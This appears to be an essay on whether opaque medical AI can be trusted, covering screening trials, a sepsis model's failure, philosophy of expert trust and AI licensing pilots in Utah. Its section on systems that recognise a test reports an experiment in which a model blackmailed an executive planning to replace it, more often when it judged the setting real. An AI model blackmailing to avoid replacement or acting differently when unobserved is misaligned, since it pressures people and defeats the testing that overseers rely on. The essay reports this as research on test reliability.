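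Simulated cases leave out much of what makes diagnosis hard. The Gatekeeper answers clearly, while real patients forget things or describe them badly. Every journal case has a disease to find, so the score doesn't measure how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with a cold. The score also counts only the final answer. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider, as HealthDay reported in *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). And no simulation can show whether patients would have lived longer. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, but EconoTimes reports that the company gave no start date.

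For evidence from real patients, the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening is much better. Its researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the system marking suspicious areas. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

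| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. The cancers that turn up between screenings matter here because finding more cancers at screening is no benefit if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The researchers showed that AI-supported screening was not worse on this measure, as they had set out to do. They did not show that it was better, because the difference between 82 and 93 is small enough to be chance.

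This is good evidence for London's view. The radiologists did not need an account of how the system reached its scores, and the women in the AI group did at least as well on the trial's main measure. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so the trial tested AI and radiologists together and does not show that a patient could rely on the system alone. It also did not measure deaths.

Few medical AI systems have evidence nearly this good. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) describes a review of the 1,357 devices using AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by then. The reviewers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Anyone who thinks tested accuracy is enough therefore has reason to object to most of these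 devices.

### Doctors who ignore accurate advice

Hatherley and colleagues think London is too quick to infer that accurate systems will improve patients' health. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may not act on advice they can't understand. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it performs well. The tendency is strongest when users are experts in the subject, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque.

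Some invented numbers show how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose doctors working alone find 70 of every 100 cancers. An opaque system finds 90, but doctors follow it only half the time, so together they find about 80. An interpretable system finds 85, and doctors follow it nine times out of ten, so together they find between 83 and 84. Doctors therefore find more cancers with the less accurate system. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a blanket preference for accuracy may also be a lethal prejudice.

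London could reply that this is a problem with doctors, and that hospitals should train them to follow good advice. Hatherley and colleagues answer that even if the doctors are prejudiced, designers have to deal with the doctors who exist. That seems right as advice to designers, but it doesn't show that a patient would be wrong to believe the opaque system. If anything, the patient in this example should hope that the doctor listens to it.

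It is also unclear what explanations would achieve. In the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, written explanations made lay people more likely to follow the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Hatherley and colleagues want models that people can understand from the start, and are themselves sceptical of explanations that a second program adds afterwards, because these only approximate what the first program did.

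Using such models may reduce accuracy less than London assumes. Hatherley and colleagues report the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least when the data are meaningful quantities such as age and blood pressure. With such data, simple models often do as well as deep neural networks, and people can also improve a simple model because they can see what it is doing. Rudin would allow opaque systems in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no interpretable system can be as accurate.

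London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque system when a simple one is as accurate. But London could object to Rudin's burden of proof, which would leave patients with a less accurate model until somebody showed that no better simple one was possible. How much this matters depends on how often simple models are less accurate, which probably varies a lot by task. Rudin may well be right about predicting readmissions from a table of hospital records, but nobody has an interpretable system that comes close to MAI-DxO at interviewing a patient and working out a rare diagnosis.

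### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Critics of opaque medical AI often cite a case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, partly so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. But a simpler model, trained on the same records and written as readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could inspect and correct.

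London denies that the network was biased. If the question is who is most likely to die given the usual care, asthmatics really are at lower risk, and the network's answer is correct. It would be a mistake to use that answer to decide who would be safe without the usual care. London concludes that hospitals should be clear about which judgments a set of data can support, and use a system only for decisions it has been tested on.

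This explains the error well, but it leaves a practical problem. The usual way to test such a model is to run it on records it has not seen, and the network would have passed, because asthmatics survived more often in those records too. A trial that sent low-scoring patients home would have exposed the mistake, but it would have harmed patients. In the real case, someone noticed the mistake beforehand because one of the models was readable.

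Defenders of opaque systems have a partial answer. A researcher can find out how asthma affects a network's score without seeing inside the network, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the results. But the researcher has to think of testing asthma first. With a readable model, anyone who looks through the rules can find the odd ones, including those nobody thought to test.

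### Records made somewhere else

A record of accuracy comes from particular hospitals at a particular time. Durán and Jongsma mention that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between the New York hospital that helped develop it and a hospital in Copenhagen.

The best-known failure was a model that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied the model and reported accuracy scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who gets sepsis above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model in 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan and got 0.63. It raised alerts for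 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis.

Epic's model used a fairly simple statistical method, although the company kept the details to itself, so opacity in the sense of this debate did not cause the problem. Defenders of tested accuracy can also point out that Wong and colleagues found the problem by testing the model's output, without needing to know how it worked. This supports London's demand for tests in more than one place, and it means that a hospital should not assume the seller's accuracy figure will hold there.

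In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the same model on about 77,000 hospital stays. Counting all the scores from each stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test when they suspect sepsis, the rankings were close to chance. The model's overall accuracy seems to have depended partly on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis, the condition it was supposed to warn them about.

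### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in use as in testing, which is not true of every machine. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested and fully controlled exhaust pollution only then.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but general-purpose AI models can pick up similar behavior without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning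 that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that this was probably a test.

The researchers did not control what the model believed, so something else may explain part of the difference. The experiment was also about blackmail, so it is weak evidence that language models diagnose patients less accurately when they think nobody is watching. A network that only sorts mammograms has no evident way to do this. A more ordinary worry about diagnosis by language models is that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed its cases with the answers, so a model may have been trained on some of them.

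Still, people who rely on a track record need some reason to think the test did not affect the behaviour it measured. Hospitals could get one by running a system on live cases, recording its verdicts without acting on them, and checking later which were right. This kind of test would be harder to distinguish from real use, because the system would receive the same inputs.

### Which figure a patient may rely on

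Suppose a system passes all of these tests. Its record is still an average, and a patient is not an average. Take 1,000 people who have a disease, of whom 100 belong to some smaller group, perhaps because of their age or an earlier operation. A specialist does equally well with both groups. An AI system does better with the larger group and much worse with the smaller one:

| People with the disease whom each detects | Specialist | AI system |
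|---|---|---|
| Larger group (900 people) | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Smaller group (100 people) | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

If a hospital must use either the AI system or the specialist for everybody, and both raise equally many false alarms, the AI system finds the disease in 60 more people. But a patient who knows they belong to the smaller group has no reason to rely on the system's overall rate of 86%, because in that group the system finds the disease half the time and the specialist finds it four times in five.

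The difference matters most for patients who are told they don't have the disease. Suppose 10% of the patients examined have it, and the specialist and the system each wrongly diagnose it in 5% of the rest. A patient from the larger group whom the system clears has about a 1.2% chance of having the disease. For a patient from the smaller group, the chance is about 5.5%, compared with 2.3% if the specialist had cleared them.

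The example also shows how a system can perform worse in a new hospital without changing. If the smaller group makes up a quarter of the people with the disease there, the system finds 80% of cases overall, the same as the specialist. If the group makes up more than a quarter, the specialist does better. A hospital that knows only the 86% figure can't tell whether the system would do better than the specialist on its own patients.

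London would answer that the hospital should do more testing, and that is a strong answer here. If the hospital knows the results for each group, it can send the smaller group to the specialist and everyone else to the AI system, without anyone having to understand the system. Together they would find 890 people, more than either finds alone.

But every patient belongs to many groups, and narrower groups have fewer cases. If a test included only ten people from the smaller group and the system found five of them, its true detection rate for that group could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the hospital could not rule out that the system was as good as the specialist. The best figure a patient can reasonably use is the one for the narrowest group that they know they belong to and that has enough test cases. Someone with no reason to think they are unusual may use the 86%, as long as the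 test population resembled the patients at their own hospital.

Understanding how a system works would help most with groups that nobody has thought to check separately. If a radiologist could see that the system assessed a patch of tissue by comparing it with the tissue around it, she might realise that surgical scars could mislead it, and ask for a test on patients with scars before it missed many cancers.

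## The case that trust in experts is trust in people who can answer

A record of accuracy is only as reliable as the people who compiled it. If a developer quietly leaves out the scans its system got wrong, a patient can't tell the published figures from honest ones. So even people who think tested accuracy is enough have to trust that someone was honest and careful. Some philosophers think trust in experts has always been trust of this kind, and that we can't trust a machine in this way.

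Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that an expert whose word we take must be competent and truthful, must have done the work carefully, and must have a fair idea of the limits of their own knowledge. A radiologist with an excellent record could still mislead a patient by only glancing at the scan at the end of a long shift, or by being too proud to admit that the image was unclear. Hardwig thought scientists depend on each other in the same way, and called the trustworthiness of the members of a research community "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

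Scientists can make fraud and carelessness less likely by checking each other's results, but at some point they still have to take somebody's word. Nobody has time to repeat everything, and the checks need trust too. A journal has to trust its reviewers to read the paper properly and report on it honestly, and it has to trust anyone who checks the reviewers to do the same.

### Koskinen's argument

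Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, asks what happens to this picture when scientists depend on opaque AI. Social epistemology is the study of how people come to know things through each other. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only because they can trust those colleagues, and trust requires someone who can take responsibility for what they do.
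3. AI systems can't take responsibility, so scientists can rely on them but can't trust them.
4. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone they can trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
5. Nobody understands a fully opaque AI system well enough to take full responsibility for how it works.
6. So our best account of why science deserves belief does not cover results that depend on such systems.

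Step 2 requires trust and not just reliance because a colleague, unlike a clock, can betray the scientists who use her results, for instance by inventing data.

A further reason, which Koskinen takes from Torsten Wilholt, is that scientists constantly make choices that the facts don't settle. A researcher studying a screening method has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. Colleagues who use the results have to trust that the researcher chose acceptably, and it makes no sense to trust a microscope in that way.

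Step 4 is why microscopes are no problem. Most doctors could not explain how an MRI scanner works, but its engineers could, so a doctor who relies on the scanner is really trusting the engineers. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where we trust the people who designed and built it.

AI differs at step 5, though the difference is easy to exaggerate. The developers of a system that reads scans make some of the important choices. Suppose they can set it to find 95 of every 100 cancers with 120 false alarms, or 85 with 40 false alarms. Whoever chooses between these settings can defend the choice. But training also affects which scans the system treats as alike, and nobody chooses that. If the system tends to overlook faint patches in images from older scanners, patients at poorer hospitals will get worse diagnoses. Nobody decided that this was acceptable, and the developers may not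 even know it is happening.

Koskinen's example is a small, colourful sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. When it appeared in a photograph, image classifiers tended to label the photograph a toaster, whatever else was in it. A scientist would notice if a system called a seagull a toaster, but the worry is that they might miss an equally bad mistake that looked plausible.

In reaching the conclusion at step 6, Koskinen doesn't claim that results produced with AI are false or that scientists should stop using it. She grants that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means. She thinks computational reliabilism describes what scientists do quite well, but objects that it leaves out trust and responsibility.

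Hardwig's earlier condition was that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Koskinen adds that this person must also be able to answer for it, which makes her argument harder to dismiss. Hardwig's critics could reply that a tested system's verdict is itself evidence, since it changes the probability that a patient has cancer. Koskinen can agree and still ask who could vouch for the choices built into the verdict.

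### Responsibility without understanding

One reply is that people often answer for things they don't understand. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, gives the example of a three-year-old whose parents have no idea how his brain produces his behaviour, but who must answer for it if he damages someone's property. Peters thinks Koskinen sets the standard too high. To take responsibility for a system, developers need to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably, but they don't need to understand everything inside it. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies escape responsibility by building systems nobody understands.

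Koskinen answered that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they cannot take "informed epistemic responsibility". Parents can pay for a window their son broke without being able to explain why he threw the ball. Likewise, a developer can compensate a patient for a missed cancer without being able to say whether the system responded to the tissue or to an irrelevant mark on the image.

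This seems like a good answer to the example of the child, but Peters (2024) has a better reply in *Living with Uncertainty*. Developers can cover part of an image and see whether the verdict changes, or retrain the system without a feature that should not matter. No single method is foolproof, but several together can give them some confidence about what the system responds to. Peters concludes that trust and responsibility come in degrees. Developers who have done this work can answer some questions about a verdict, and more than developers who have only measured the system's accuracy.

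If Peters is right, step 5 is true but less damaging than it looks. Nobody can take *full* responsibility for an opaque system, but science probably never required that of anyone. Koskinen says that no researcher is aware of all the assumptions behind their own work. She thinks the cases still differ because scientists, however they came to believe a claim, can publish a justification for others to examine. With an opaque system, there may be no justification beyond its output and an approximate account of what produced it.

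### AlphaFold2

Jakob Ortmann's *Of Opaque Oracles* offers a counterexample from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does in the body. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years. AlphaFold2, made by the AI company DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and nobody can fully follow how.

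A competition called CASP gave biologists good reason to believe it anyway. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimental scientists have recently worked out but not yet published. They give competing teams only the sequences, and independent assessors compare each prediction with the measured shape. The teams can't adjust their systems to fit the answers because they haven't seen them.

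The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors line up the predicted shape with the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 82.5.

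AlphaFold2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. For some proteins, it scored almost 90 while the next best method scored about 20, a score that the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi described as nonsense in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Some of AlphaFold2's predictions scored above 95, which AlQuraishi counted as within experimental accuracy.

Ortmann concludes that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. They do need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable for a particular purpose, from trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly.

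The second requirement means that trust is still needed. Biologists who believe the CASP results trust the organisers to have kept the answers secret, the experimenters to have measured the shapes carefully, and the assessors to have scored everyone fairly. These people can lie or be careless, and others can blame them for it. So Ortmann and Koskinen disagree less than they first appear to. Both think responsible people have to stand behind a result, but Ortmann thinks they need only be able to answer for the test, while Koskinen wants someone who can answer for the system.

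Ortmann seems to be right about AlphaFold2, since a biologist who had seen the CASP results could reasonably expect the next prediction to be good. Biologists' behaviour also fits Ortmann's account. *Scientific slop* (2026) observes that scientists adopted AlphaFold for its results and objected only later, when the company initially restricted access to AlphaFold 3, which made its results harder to reproduce. They demanded the means to test the system, although a practice isn't justified just because it is widespread.

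### When nobody can check the answer

Ortmann's argument relies heavily on the fact that protein shapes can be measured, but nobody has measured the shapes of most proteins. Experimenters have worked out roughly 200,000 structures, while the public AlphaFold database contains more than 200 million predictions. According to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, scientists mostly accept these predictions as they are and use them in further modelling, such as the search for new drugs, and do experiments much later.

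This is reasonable if the untested proteins are similar enough to the tested ones, and researchers are still studying how far that holds. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes comparisons with many experimental structures to find where the system does well and badly. In work described by Berkeley Lab, researchers recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that experiments should confirm. They point out that the same sequence can form more than one crystal structure, so a single prediction may miss a shape that matters.

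*Starting at Go* compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the orbits of the planets well before Newton explained them. Newton's theory also let astronomers work out when Kepler's laws would be slightly wrong, because planets pull on each other as well as on the sun. A comparable theory of AlphaFold would help biologists predict its errors, but they don't have one, so they have to find the errors by experiment. They can still find them this way, since a drug designed for the wrong protein shape will probably fail in a laboratory long before anyone takes it.

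Medicine has some similar cases. A woman whose mammogram looks clear doesn't get a biopsy, but researchers can count the cancers that later appear in women like her, as they did in the Swedish screening trial. Those counts give her good reason to believe the result even though nobody will check it before she acts on it. Ortmann's argument requires a fair sample of checked cases.

Other medical questions are harder to check. Suppose an AI system tells a patient that a small tumour will eventually kill him, and a surgeon removes it. If the patient is alive and well ten years later, nobody can find out whether the surgery saved him or the tumour would never have grown. Researchers can learn how often such tumours are dangerous by comparing patients who had surgery with patients who waited. But they can't score the system's predictions for patients who had surgery against a list of right answers,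 as the assessors did at CASP.

For some questions there isn't even an average to measure. If a treatment would give a patient six more months of life, most of them in hospital, no experiment can show whether it is worth having. A system might advise the patient to accept it, but no test like CASP, which compares predicted protein structures with experimental ones, could score that advice. The patient can only weigh the reasons for and against, and would do better with someone who can give reasons and explain their assumptions about the patient's life.

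AlphaFold2 shows that scientists don't always need someone who understands the systems they rely on, because people could independently establish that its predicted protein shapes were reliable. Where they can't establish reliability independently, Koskinen's demand for someone who can answer for the result is much more compelling.

### Like an instrument, an expert or neither

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the method behind AlphaFold2 and most other modern AI, but that accuracy on test data isn't enough to justify it, because developers can train several networks that do equally well on the same test and then perform very differently in use. For example, two systems might each read 95% of the test scans correctly, but at a new hospital one might read 94% correctly and the other 80%. If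 nobody can see what the two systems learned, it is hard to know in advance which one to buy.

Instruments can also work without anyone understanding why. People used mercury thermometers before they could explain why mercury expands, and Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses. Duede thinks people were justified in relying on these instruments because a stable physical process connected each instrument to what it measured. Once people had found the conditions under which a thermometer worked, they could expect it to keep working under them.

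The same seems to go for aspirin, which worked through a stable mechanism before anyone knew what it was. A trained network has no such physical connection to the patient's disease. It is a mathematical function fitted to examples, and the pattern it learned may not hold elsewhere. This difference is a better objection to London's aspirin analogy than the fact that nobody understood how the drug worked.

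Duede doesn't think a network is like a weather simulation either, because the network has no equations that scientists could defend. Duede also doesn't think reliance on experts is a good model for reliance on networks. Duede imagines a physicist who believes a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. The physicist can't follow the proof, but the mathematician's reputation and the review are good reasons to think it is sound, though only because other people can follow it. Nobody can evaluate a network's reasons for its outputs in this way, if it has any.

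According to Duede, tools that explain individual outputs don't remove the difference. They typically estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, and researchers then infer what the network was responding to. Mathematicians who want to know why a colleague believes a theorem can read the proof instead of asking about a series of slightly different theorems.

Duede suggests that scientists can justify their reliance on a network by studying it through observation and experiment, as they would study something in nature. This fits well with Ortmann's view, but it requires more than one successful competition. If the test results alone don't show when a network will fail, researchers have to look for the failures.

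### Expertise and authority

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine raise a more basic objection to the argument from precedent. They argue that AI systems aren't experts at all, because expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and AI systems have neither. Besides giving a protein's correct shape, an expert on proteins can say why a change to the sequence would make it unstable, notice that a question rests on a mistake, and work out how to study a problem nobody has seen before.

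The way philosophers define experts gives this some support. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, distinguishes accounts on which experts provide laypeople with information they lack from accounts on which experts contribute to the progress of their field, and defends the second kind. On the first kind, a system that reliably answers laypeople's questions looks a lot like an expert. On the second, it has to advance its field, though AlphaFold2, which has predicted millions of protein shapes, has surely contributed to biology in some sense. Ferrario and colleagues give a stronger reason to deny that AlphaFold2 is an expert: it doesn't understand what it predicts.

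They do allow that a person and an AI system can together form an expert if the person uses the system successfully. A radiologist who knows when to doubt a system's output might be an example. They think we should discuss trusting this combination, not the system alone.

Koskinen doubts similar proposals, including the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that tools can become part of a person's mind and that we needn't monitor them any more than we monitor our own memory. Koskinen replies that scientists don't treat memory so casually. Historians, for instance, don't accept people's recollections without question. A scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking about it can also stop and explain how it works, or ask someone who can, but nobody can explain how an opaque system works.

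Whether the radiologist and the system together deserve trust therefore depends on what the radiologist does. If she can spot many of the system's mistakes and explain why she overruled it, she can answer for at least part of the diagnosis. If she signs whatever it produces, the patient has someone to complain to, but no one who knows anything about the diagnosis beyond how accurate the system is.

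Majszak and Sartori would say that much of this misses the point, because they defend the comparison with experts as a claim about "epistemic authority and trust", not about expertise. They conclude that Boisseau's objections fail when the comparison is understood this way.

We have good reasons to separate expertise from authority. Croce (2025) argues in *Experts, Epistemic Authorities, and the Problem of Public Exposure* that an expert who can't communicate with the public may not be an authority for laypeople. Authority without expertise also seems possible. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports the philosopher Rico Hauswald's argument that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because people defer to it, know less than it provides and can't follow how it works, much as with human authorities. According to IBME's *New Publication*, even Ferrario and colleagues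 allow AI a weak kind of authority in some contexts.

So the claim that AI systems aren't experts does little to weaken the argument from precedent. Whether we should rely on a system doesn't depend on whether we call it an expert. A patient who wants to know whether a scan shows cancer can have good reason to believe a well-tested system that understands nothing about cancer. In *Trusting Experts?*, Di Nucci makes a related point about definitions, arguing that if "expertise requires trust" means only that nobody is an expert without being trustworthy, it is either obvious or empty.

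But Majszak and Sartori's distinction doesn't answer Koskinen's argument, which never depended on AI being an expert. They want to show that AI can be a source of trust as well as authority, but she thinks trust requires someone who can take responsibility. If a system misses a patient's cancer because of something it learned from older scanners, the patient can reasonably resent a developer who knew about the problem and said nothing, or a hospital that never checked, but not the system itself.

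## The case that institutions carry the trust and can be built for AI

A patient who blames a hospital for never checking its AI system holds the hospital responsible, not the machine. Defenders of the third position think trust in medicine already depends mostly on institutions. They argue that patients trust a doctor they don't know because of the schools, examiners, supervisors and licensing boards behind the doctor, and that patients could rely on an opaque AI system if similar arrangements supported it.

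### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning (2022) apply this idea to medical AI in *Putting explainable AI in context*. They borrow an observation about consent forms from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs one before delicate surgery can't tell from it whether the surgeon is any good. The form satisfies patients only because they already trust medicine, with its long apprenticeships, certifications, peer oversight and professional codes.

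Theunissen and Browning think accuracy scores and heat maps are like consent forms, because they help a doctor only if she already has good grounds to trust the people who built and installed the system. So she needs an *institutional explanation*, an account of why she should rely on this system in her own clinic. It covers how the developers trained the system, which patients it suits, how clinicians helped design it, and who audits it and how often, but not why the system called a particular scan cancer.

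Suppose a dermatologist uses a system that looks for melanoma in photographs. She knows its developers trained it mostly on photographs of light-skinned people, so it is probably less reliable on darker skin. She can use it sensibly without knowing how it weighed the pixels in a given photograph. Theunissen and Browning point out that she would defend her own reliability in much the same way. She learned from pictures under a supervisor, she is more comfortable with some conditions and skin types than others, and she is usually right but sometimes wrong.

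They also discuss a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images, but real clinics often produced blurry or dim ones, which it read badly or not at all. London would respond with more testing, but somebody has to choose the tests, run them honestly and tell the nurses that the system handles blurry images poorly.

After gruelling chemotherapy had removed a patient's cancer, staff pressed her to have another round because an AI system predicted that it would make a recurrence much less likely. They couldn't tell her how the system's developers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable on or when anyone had last evaluated it. Even if the prediction was accurate, she had no way to judge how much weight to give it against the misery of more treatment. This is only an anecdote, from a friend of Theunissen or Browning.

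A systematic review, *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, contrasts this view with that of Durán and Jongsma, who hold that a reliable system is trustworthy. Theunissen and Browning shift the burden to the institution that uses the system. *Beyond the algorithm*, on radiology and oncology, draws on sociologists who think patients trust the health system because of the doctors they meet, and trust those doctors because of the health system. This creates a risk that patients will extend the trust doctors earned to a new AI system when a hospital installs it, whether or not anyone has checked the AI as carefully as doctors are checked.

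### What a medical licence is worth

Goldman treated credentials as a kind of agreement among experts, but researchers can also test whether credentials predict performance. In 2007, Robyn Tamblyn of McGill University and colleagues did this for 3,424 doctors who had taken Canada's national clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. According to NEJM Clinician, the examination used simulated patients in situations that call for good communication, such as a refusal of treatment for a terminal illness. Medical regulators received 1,116 complaints about the doctors over an average of 6.5 years in practice.

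Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints* reports the main result, that a communication score two standard deviations lower (roughly the gap between the 84th and 16th percentiles) went with 1.17 more retained complaints per 100 doctors a year, an increase of 38%. That implies a rise from about 3.1 complaints per 100 doctors a year to about 4.3, so at least 95 of every 100 low-scoring doctors had no such complaint in a given year. The examination predicts differences between groups fairly well, but a score is little help in judging any one doctor.

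Complaints are also a rough measure of care, since patients can dislike a good doctor. In 2024 Bradley Gray and colleagues studied deaths instead, using about 455,000 hospital stays of Medicare patients treated by 6,898 recently trained doctors. Patients whose doctors had scored in the top quarter on the internal medicine certification exam were 8% less likely to die within a week than those whose doctors had scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of all the patients died that soon, so the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. Supervisors' overall ratings of the same doctors during training did not predict deaths.

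Both studies compare doctors who qualified, so neither can show how badly the people who failed would have practised, which matters most for deciding whether to require a licence at all. Those who pass also vary widely in ways that patients cannot see from the licence. The Medical Council of Canada reports that the clinical skills scores of doctors entering practice in the two provinces spanned about seven standard deviations.

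This lowers the standard AI must meet in one respect, since an AI credential could be quite imperfect and still be as informative as a medical one. But it also means that examinations can't be the only basis for patients' trust in doctors. Some of that trust must rest on the years of supervision before doctors get a licence and the threat of losing it afterwards.

### Proposals to license AI

In September 2026 the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir, published a new version of a model law under which American states would license companies to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a new company would get a provisional licence for two years, then a full one if its system did at least as well as "a reasonably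 prudent human healthcare provider". Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither state passed one.

The provisional period resembles a doctor's supervised early years. Unlike a doctor, though, the company would get its provisional licence automatically, on its own sworn statement, if the state failed to decide on its application within 90 days. A patient who saw such a licence couldn't tell whether anyone had examined the system.

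It is also unclear how good a system should have to be. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said nobody knows.

### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

Utah is already trying something similar. In October 2025 two state offices signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions, to let its AI renew prescriptions. The service started in January 2026. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described this as "giving something that is not human a medical license", in Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

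Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agrees only not to enforce certain licensing laws over these renewals as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. The state expressly declined to endorse the technology, and patients keep their right to sue.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Human checking decreases in stages:

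| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and the state can end the pilot at any time.

These stages would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose the system approves one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, and each patient asks for one renewal. The chance that phase one includes a dangerous renewal is about 22%, rising to 71% by the end of phase two. After that, doctors would see at most one in ten renewals.

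Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counts. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. The article also describes a second phase in which the company would check only 10% of cases. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. The office has since begun an independent review.

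The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's new stomach ulcer, the reviewer might not find out either. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, points out that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous for a patient with an ulcer. In May the Utah Office of AI Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which might reveal problems that a patient forgets to mention.

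The pilot also shows how hard it is to reproduce the institutions behind a medical licence. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. They added that the board's role is advisory and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. But patients trust a licence partly because of who backs it, and most of the board that advises Utah on licensing doctors wanted this system suspended.

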